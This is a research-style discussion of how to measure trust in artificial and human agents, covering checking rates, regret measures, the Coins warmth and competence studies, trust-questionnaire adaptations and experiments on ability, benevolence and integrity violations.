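Less checking is good only if *b* is accurate. A trustor with *b* = 0.9 relies on its partners without checking, so if only half of them are helpers, it averages 2.7 points instead of the 3.2 it would get by checking. A trustor with *b* = 0.6 checks, so if 95% of its partners are helpers, it averages 4.73 points instead of the 5.13 it would get by relying on them without checking.

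Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, also measure trust by how often an agent chooses not to check its partner's move, where each check reduces the agent's payoff. They object to measuring trust by cooperation, because cooperation is an outcome and trust is one of its causes. One of their strategies checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, and then checks only occasionally. In simulated populations where agents copy successful strategies, this strategy could outcompete tit-for-tat in many games. Tit-for-tat repeats the partner's last move, so it has to check every round and its payoff is reduced each time.

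The simulations also include a strategy that cooperates until its partner reaches the threshold and defects from then on. Until then, its record is the same as a sincere cooperator's. If the trustor then checks one round in ten, it takes ten rounds on average to notice the betrayal. Trusting strategies still increased cooperation when the population included these exploiters. For measurement, though, the exploiters show that a trustor may stop checking because of a good record without having learned anything about its partner's benevolence or integrity.

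### How language models check their teammates

*Trust Between AI Agents* applies this kind of measure to six language models that have since been superseded. Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each can solve one part. For the other parts, it sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer, and it can spend one of its four coins to work out a part itself. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If no agent submits a password in a round, one dies at random. Three of the agents run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script that determines when its answers are wrong.

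The measure of trust is

change in checking = checks per game with memory − checks per game without memory

The memoryless version of each model cannot learn from earlier games, so it shows how cautious the model is with strangers. If the version with memory is much less cautious with a reliable teammate, that is evidence of trust.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a teammate that is always right | After one failure in the first game | Share of checks on the scripted teammate: no memory, then after one failure |
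|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24%, 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7%, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3%, 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26%, 22% |

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 checked a reliable team about equally often, but Opus made 3.5 fewer checks per game than its memoryless version, while the mini model made only 0.8 fewer than its own. Neither the checking rates nor the scores alone would have revealed this difference. With a reliable teammate, the two models earned almost the same score, 3.44 coins for the mini model and 3.39 for Opus.

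After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at the teammate responsible. The two Claude models spread theirs across the team, including agents that made no mistakes. This is a reason to record whom a trustor checks as well as how often. The drop in total checking has a related weakness as a measure, because it partly reflects trust in the other two teammates, which are copies of the same model.

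The timing of failures also affected suspicion. When the scripted teammate failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate in the games where the teammate was right. When the teammate failed in the first and fifth games, the figure was 24%, close to an equal share. Both schedules had two failures, and the second included a more recent one, so the difference came from how the model interpreted the record.

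In this game, checking mainly reflects doubts about ability, because the scripted teammate makes no promises and has nothing to gain by giving a wrong answer. A model might still suspect sabotage, but it would check the same way as if it suspected an arithmetic mistake.

The study also has no standard for how much checking would have been right. With a reliable teammate, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.4 checks per game and earned the highest score, but that does not establish that 0.4 was the best number.

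### Measuring the loss from misplaced reliance

Chu and Huang provide such a standard by specifying every probability and cost in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions. A program can then calculate the best choice at every point, given the evidence the trustor has seen. The regret of a decision is the extra cost it leads to:

g = Q(h, a) − V(h)

*Q(h, a)* is the expected total cost of taking action *a* after history *h* and choosing well from then on, and *V(h)* is the lowest cost available. Dividing the regret by the gap between the best and worst actions makes scenarios with different stakes comparable. In the checking example at *b* = 0.5, relying earns 0.5 points less than checking, and working alone, the worst option, earns 1.2 less. The scaled regret of relying is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42.

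OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Other models bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to test either of two partners first, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios.

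Sonnet 5's results show why the number of checks alone is a poor measure of calibration. In 15 scenarios, the best choice was to accept a slightly worse result at first to learn about a partner by working with it. Sonnet chose the better immediate result in 14 of them. Seven of these cases had a matching scenario in which the same kind of information came from a paid audit. Sonnet bought the audit every time, so it was willing to pay for information but overlooked what it could learn by working with a partner.

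Regret can reveal a misjudgement of any quality that affects the costs, including integrity in the few scenarios about commitments. It cannot show which quality the trustor misjudged unless the scenario varies only one. High regret may also arise without a false belief. When Chu and Huang gave models the correct probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

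Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a simpler measure, the trust calibration distance:

T = best possible total reward − total reward obtained

They tested it on records of people making decisions with AI advice, not on pairs of artificial agents. In one set of 2,400 predictions about speed dating, each worth one point, people scored 1,537 after seeing the advice, so their distance from a perfect score was 863. A learning algorithm that saw the details of each case and everyone's opinions reduced this distance to about 137. Some of the improvement may have come from predicting the dates better rather than from judging whose opinion to trust.

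The distance also counts bad luck as miscalibration, because it compares the trustor with someone who knows every outcome in advance. Suppose a trustee with *p* = 0.9 always helps. A trustor that relies on it in 100 encounters makes the best choice each time and expects 540 points. Someone who knew which ten attempts would fail could work alone on those ten and earn 560, so the distance is 20. With *p* = 0.5, relying is still the best choice, but the distance rises to 100. The regret is zero in both cases, because it compares the trustor's choice with the best choice given the available evidence.

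The distance can be useful when the experimenter doesn't know the true probabilities, as with real decisions. Since it depends on whether advice was correct, it mostly reflects how well the team used its members' ability and contains no information about their benevolence or integrity.

### Making reliance depend on one quality

An experimenter can learn more from reliance by pairing the trustor with the same trustee under different conditions. The direct measures of the trustee's three qualities already require encounters with no private item, with an item but no promise, and with both an item and a promise. Recording whether the trustor relies on the trustee in each condition shows which quality the trustor doubts. The table gives the best choices for a trustor that has access to its partner's settings when the item is worth 3.

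| Trustee | No item | Item, no promise | Item and a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, *p* = 0.9 | Rely | Work alone | Work alone |
| Promise-bound, *p* = 0.9, *c* = 1.5 | Rely | Work alone | Rely |
| Benevolent, *p* = 0.9, *w* = 0.4 | Rely | Rely | Rely |
| Any of these types with *p* = 0.2 | Work alone | Work alone | Work alone |

If a trustor works alone even when there is no item, it doubts the trustee's ability. If it relies only when there is no item, it doubts both benevolence and integrity. The experimenter can compare these choices with the trustee's actual settings to see which quality the trustor has misjudged.

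A benevolent trustee helps with or without a promise, so the experimenter can't tell from the trustor's choices in this table what it believes about that trustee's integrity. As in the direct measure of integrity, the experimenter can raise the item's value to 4.96, which is 1 more than helping is worth to this trustee. The trustor should then rely on the trustee after a promise only if it believes in the trustee's integrity.

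If promises have a price, the most a trustor will pay for one measures this belief. Suppose a trustor has an able partner that will take the item if it has made no promise, and the trustor thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner would keep a promise. Relying on the partner after a promise is worth 0.8 × 5.4 = 4.32 points, compared with 2 for working alone, so the trustor should pay up to 2.32 for the promise. At 50%, it should pay no more than 0.70. If it pays 2.32 for promises that its partners keep half the time, it is overestimating their integrity by 30 percentage points.

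## Checking the settings against human judgement

An artificial trustor's choices can reveal whether it distinguishes ability, benevolence and integrity, but Mayer and his co-authors described what people perceive. A setting can change a trustee's behaviour without changing people's opinion of it, so an experimenter who calls *w* benevolence, or who wants people to work with the trained agents, has reason to check whether people see a trustee with a higher *w* as more benevolent.

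One reason is that people usually see only a few encounters. If someone watches two trustees try to help three times each, one with *p* = 0.9 and the other with *p* = 0.6, the weaker trustee will succeed at least as often as the stronger one about a third of the time. People may also explain a trustee's behaviour differently from the experimenter, for example by blaming a broken promise on a software fault.

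To check the settings, the experimenter can have people play with the agents, rate their qualities, and then choose whether to play again. The choice is useful because it affects what people earn, and the ratings don't.

### Four partners in a coin game

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* reports three such experiments, with a total of 501 people. In the game, Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room where coins of both colours appear. A player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour also makes the other player lose 2 points. An agent that leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point to spare its partner a loss of 2, which is worthwhile if its *w* is above 0.5.

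Each of the four agents had a different combination of social value orientation, either 0° (selfish) or 45° (prosocial), and error setting, either 0 or 0.5 (about half of all actions random). They had trained only with copies of themselves, so people were unfamiliar partners.

In the first study, 101 people each played twelve one-minute games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. After every game they rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the other two into a competence score. After every second game, people also said which of their last two partners they preferred.

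The second study, with 99 people, added 2 points to both players' rewards for every coin collected, so nobody could lose points. The third used the same payoffs, but each of its 301 participants met only one agent. They played one game, rated the agent, and chose whether to play another game with it or alone.

Both settings had the intended effects in all three studies. People rated prosocial agents as warmer than selfish ones, and steady agents as more competent than error-prone ones. For each effect, the table gives the F statistic, which compares the variation in ratings that the setting explains with the variation left unexplained. The last three columns compare three models for predicting people's preferences or, in the third study, their choice of partner. They give each model's Akaike information criterion, where a lower value means a better model and values are comparable only within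 a row.

| Study | Effect of angle on warmth | Effect of errors on competence | Prediction from the agent's identity | Prediction from the person's score | Prediction from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,006.8 | 70.6 | 1,661.9 | 1,697.2 | 1,611.2 |
| 2 | 981.9 | 76.0 | 1,608.7 | 2,049.4 | 1,510.4 |
| 3 | 103.4 | 35.3 | 372.5 | 390.5 | 356.2 |

Ratings gave the best predictions every time. By another measure of fit, they explained about 24% of the variation in the third study's choices, compared with 19% for the agent's identity and 10% for the score. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the same partner again by 2.10, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%.

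Ratings may predict choices better than the agent's identity does because they also reflect what happened in each person's game. A selfish agent does less damage if few of its partner's coins appear near it. However, people in the third study rated the agents shortly before choosing, which may have encouraged them to make choices that matched their ratings. The researchers assigned agents at random, so we can attribute the differences in ratings to the settings. They did not vary warmth ratings independently, so the link between warmth and choice could partly reflect something else, such as the person's mood after a good game.

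Unexpectedly, with warmth held constant, people in the first two studies preferred the partner they rated as less competent, with odds ratios of 0.78 and 0.81 per point. In the third study, competence made no significant difference. The preference may be partly because an efficient selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins, and people did prefer the error-prone selfish agent to the steady one. But in the second study, an agent that collected a coin of its own colour also earned its partner 2 points, so people had reason to want a competent prosocial partner. McKee, Bai and Fiske leave the causes to further research.

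### How warmth and competence relate to Mayer's qualities

In the Coins study, competence means how effectively someone can achieve their own interests, and warmth means how well their goals align with those of the person judging them. Neither exactly matches any of Mayer's qualities.

In the original version of Coins, people rely on their partner to leave certain coins alone, so the relevant ability in Mayer's sense is telling the coins apart and avoiding the wrong ones. A partner could be bad at this but very good at collecting coins. People rating competence may have been thinking mainly of collecting, which would help explain why they did not value competence.

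Warmth is closest to benevolence, but it may also include integrity. A prosocial agent leaves its partner's coins alone because taking them would lower the partner's score. An agent with *w* = 0 and a large penalty for taking other players' property would behave the same way, and people could reasonably call either agent well-intentioned. The four ratings don't cover promises, fairness or principles, which would distinguish the two agents.

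The agents in Coins also had no special attachment to the person they played with. A high warmth rating is therefore evidence that people noticed an agent's consideration for others, but not that they saw the attachment Mayer's benevolence implies.

### Rating scales written for managers

An experimenter can avoid merging benevolence and integrity by asking about them separately. Many researchers adapt a questionnaire by Mayer and Davis, which has six items on ability, five on benevolence and six on integrity. Mayer and Davis wrote it to measure employees' trust in top management, so some items do not suit a software agent.

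In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments that used an adapted version of the questionnaire. In both, a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear before going in. The adapted version left out the item saying that management "will go out of its way to help me", because the robot could not do this. It also left out three of the six integrity items, including those on justice and fairness, and kept those on consistency, values and sound principles.

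These changes were sensible for that task, but they removed the item closest to helping at a loss. An experiment with promises would do better to keep that item, give the trustee a chance to go out of its way to help, and add an item on whether the trustee does what it has promised.

The reanalysis also found that people's own success affected how they rated the robot. The robot's advice followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version got different results only because they differed in when they followed the advice. Each additional correct decision went with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.10 higher in the other, with the robot's version and the share of advice followed held constant. Ten more correct decisions would correspond to a rating about 1.0 to 1.3 points higher for the same robot.

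The evidence for ability was weaker, and integrity ratings rose with correct decisions in only one of the two experiments. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about the mission may have influenced their ratings, but they were reanalysing old data and could not test this. People who made better decisions may also have differed in other ways.

The worked example allows a more direct test, because chance determines whether help succeeds. Suppose a trustee with *p* = 0.7 always chooses to help. Some people will receive 6 points and others nothing. If those who received nothing rate the trustee as less benevolent than the others do, the outcome has influenced their judgement. The experimenter has to show people the trustee's choice, though, so that they don't mistake failed help for theft.

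### Three ways to let a partner down

If people can distinguish ability, benevolence and integrity, they should mark a clumsy partner down mainly on ability and a dishonest one mainly on integrity. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, with 44 people and the full 17-item questionnaire.

Participants started with $50 of real money. In each of five rounds, they could lend between $1 and $13 to a partner, who used it to earn more by collecting boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was either a person working for the researchers or a small humanoid robot, and in both cases its moves were prerecorded. Before each loan, the partner promised a specific return. Participants watched it collect boxes but could not see how much it earned.

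In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let them down in one of three ways:

- **Ability:** it ran into buildings and searched areas where there were no boxes.
- **Benevolence:** it collected mostly red boxes, whose earnings it could not share with the participant.
- **Integrity:** it collected boxes as well as before but returned less than it had promised.

The amount returned was the same in all three conditions, so differences in people's ratings could not come from how much money they received.

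The ability violation lowered ability ratings more than the benevolence and integrity violations did. Benevolence and integrity ratings fell after every kind of violation, but neither these ratings nor the amount of money people lent differed significantly between kinds. So participants recognised poor performance, but their ratings did not show that they could tell a selfish partner from one that broke its word.

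The study is too small to establish that people can't tell the three violations apart. With three violations and two kinds of partner, each combination had only about seven people, and Alarcon and colleagues describe their sample as underpowered. The violations may also have overlapped. The partner made a promise before every loan and returned the same amount in all three conditions, so people in the ability and benevolence conditions may also have received less than it promised, which would have given them reason to lower their integrity ratings. Rounds without promises would have removed this problem.

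Ratings did not differ significantly between human and robot partners on any quality. After the violations, however, people lent more to the robot than to the person. The researchers had expected people to become more cautious with the robot after an ability or integrity violation.

### Explanations that mention principles

An agent can also claim to have integrity. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, studied such claims with 160 people who estimated the calories in photographs of food. An AI system suggested an answer with one of four kinds of explanation. A baseline explanation gave the source of the data and a calorie count. The others began by stating that it was important to be honest, transparent, or fair and unbiased:

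- The honesty explanation described how uncertain the system was and why.
- The transparency explanation described how the system reached its answer, with pictures of similar dishes.
- The fairness explanation warned of possible bias. In one case, the people who had labelled an Indian curry were all from Western populations and none was a chef.

The researchers compared which party the person believed was better at the task, which party actually was, and which one the person chose to rely on. Trust is appropriate if all three agree. If someone relies on an AI they believe is worse, but it is actually better, then under the definition this is an inconsistency with a good outcome. A measure based only on the choice would score it the same as appropriate trust. According to TU Delft (2024), which published the study's code, the researchers recorded reliance as 0 or 1, so a hesitant choice and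 a confident one count equally.

Fairness explanations led to appropriate trust more often than honesty or transparency explanations did. Honesty explanations were better at raising people's reported trust and restoring it after it fell. An experimenter who measured only reported trust would therefore have chosen honesty explanations over fairness explanations.

These results do not establish that people can detect integrity. Mehrotra and colleagues define trustworthiness in this task as ability, meaning how well each party performs the task. The explanations also contained information about ability. For instance, a warning about who labelled the curry gives people a reason to doubt the answer for that dish, whether or not they think the system is fair. The explanations about principles were also more than twice as long as the baseline, averaging 125 to 130 words compared with 55.

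The system also lost nothing by saying that honesty mattered, and it never had an incentive to give a false answer. A trustee with *c* = 0 could produce the same sentence. An experimenter could test whether people's integrity ratings follow statements or behaviour by giving a promise-keeping trustee and a promise-breaking one identical statements about honesty.

### Reversing the roles in a supermarket

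In another experiment from Delft, people were the trustees. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, studied which signs an artificial agent could use to judge a human teammate. They had 54 people spend ten minutes collecting products in a simulated supermarket for two agents, X and Z. The agents followed a script and did not judge anyone. The researchers calculated the signs afterwards from records of what people did.

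People chose which agent to help each time. They could also give up, or press "Collected" without having collected the product, which counted as a lie.

| Action | Personal score | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the product | 10 | 10 |
| Lie about delivering it | 10 | −5 |
| Give up | −5 | −5 |

The signs followed the researchers' 2022 proposal. Favouritism, for example, was the share of successful deliveries that went to X, and lying and giving up counted against integrity. The researchers compared these signs with how people rated their own qualities.

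To create some variation, they told one group to imagine that X was a friend. Its members rated their own benevolence toward X at 4.6 on average, compared with 3.6 in a group without the story, though the difference was uncertain. But in both groups, about 60% of successful deliveries went to X. Across all participants, self-rated benevolence correlated only about 0.3 with the share of successful deliveries that went to X.

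Another group imagined that their pay depended on their personal score, which gave them a reason to lie. Almost nobody lied or gave up, so the experiment could reveal little about integrity. Participants were on a call with the experimenter, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that some felt observed.

People's behaviour seemed to depend more on effort. Fifty people answered a question about their goals, and could choose several. 39 wanted to collect as many products as possible, 26 looked for products that seemed easy to find from their pictures, and 25 looked for products nearby. Only two said they were trying to help X in particular. The researchers concluded that people's strategy and their weighing of effort against reward mattered most, but they based this on the goals question and on watching people play, and did not test it by varying the effort.

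The result is still a useful warning about artificial trustees. If X's product happens to be the nearer of two 60% of the time, a selfish trustee that always collects the nearer product will give X the same share of deliveries as people who were supposed to be X's friends did.

The experiment can't show whether people would recognise such a trustee's benevolence, because nobody in it judged an artificial trustee. It also had no independent measure of the human trustees' benevolence, so a weak correlation could mean that the sign was poor or that people rated themselves inaccurately. With trained policies, the experimenter can compare the signs with the settings. But people also have goals and habits that *p*, *w* and *c* don't describe, so signs that work well for these policies may fail for people.

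### What people can judge in a short task

Mayer and colleagues expected judgements of benevolence to take time to develop, but in Coins people distinguished prosocial from selfish agents after a single short game. This was easy because each time one of the partner's coins appeared, the agent could take it or leave it, and the partner could see which it did. People can therefore recognise considerate behaviour quickly when a task gives them many clear examples, although it is harder to recognise that an agent is attached to them in particular.

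These studies provide no comparable evidence for integrity. Participants in the maze experiment did not reliably distinguish integrity from benevolence, the supermarket task produced too few lies to analyse, and the calorie task tested statements about principles. None of the three tasks gave people a fair chance to compare a trustee's conduct with and without a promise.

A better test could use the four trustees in the worked example with *p* = 0.9. Each person would play several rounds with one of them, some with a promise and some without, and see what the trustee chose each time. In some rounds, the item would need to be worth 4.96, because the two benevolent trustees behave identically when it is worth 3.

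Afterwards, people would rate the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. They would also choose twice between playing with it again and working alone for 2 points a round, once with promises available and once without. Someone who has understood the promise-bound trustee should rate its integrity higher than its benevolence, and should play with it again only if it can make promises. If people rate both qualities similarly but choose correctly, the problem may be in the questionnaire.

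### Reasons, shared history and accountability

Even if the ratings follow the settings, people may be judging things the settings leave out, such as the reason for an action. A 0° agent in Coins is indifferent to its partner's reward, but some participants described such agents as "hostile" or felt taunted by them. They had inferred ill will, which would correspond to a negative *w*. People may also miss a selfish motive. Alarcon and colleagues note that the robot keeping money for itself may have confused people, since a robot has no use for money. Similarly, a person who can't see why a robot would want the private item may treat its theft as a malfunction. The experimenter should therefore explain what the trustee gains, and could test the effect of inferred reasons by giving people different explanations of identical behaviour.

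The settings also omit shared history. Two copies of a policy have the same *p*, *w* and *c*, even if only one of them has worked with the trustor before. After twenty encounters, an experimenter could replace a trustee with an exact copy under a new name and ask people to rate it. If benevolence ratings fall, the earlier ratings depended partly on the relationship. An invented history is a poor substitute, since people in the supermarket tended to forget that X was supposed to be their friend. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to study long-term connections between people and AI to fully understand what benevolence contributes to trust.

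The settings also leave out accountability. The penalty *c* makes a trustee less likely to break a promise, but it gives the trustor no way to demand an explanation or an apology. This may affect how people interpret a breach. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought a robot capable of betraying them.

An experimenter could add accountability by letting people report broken promises and deducting points from the trustee, but this would make integrity harder to measure. A selfish trustee with *p* = 0.9 gains only 1.2 points by taking an item worth 3 instead of helping, so a deduction of more than 1.2 points would make it keep its promise even with *c* = 0. To measure *c*, the experimenter would still need rounds in which the trustee can tell that nobody is able to report it.
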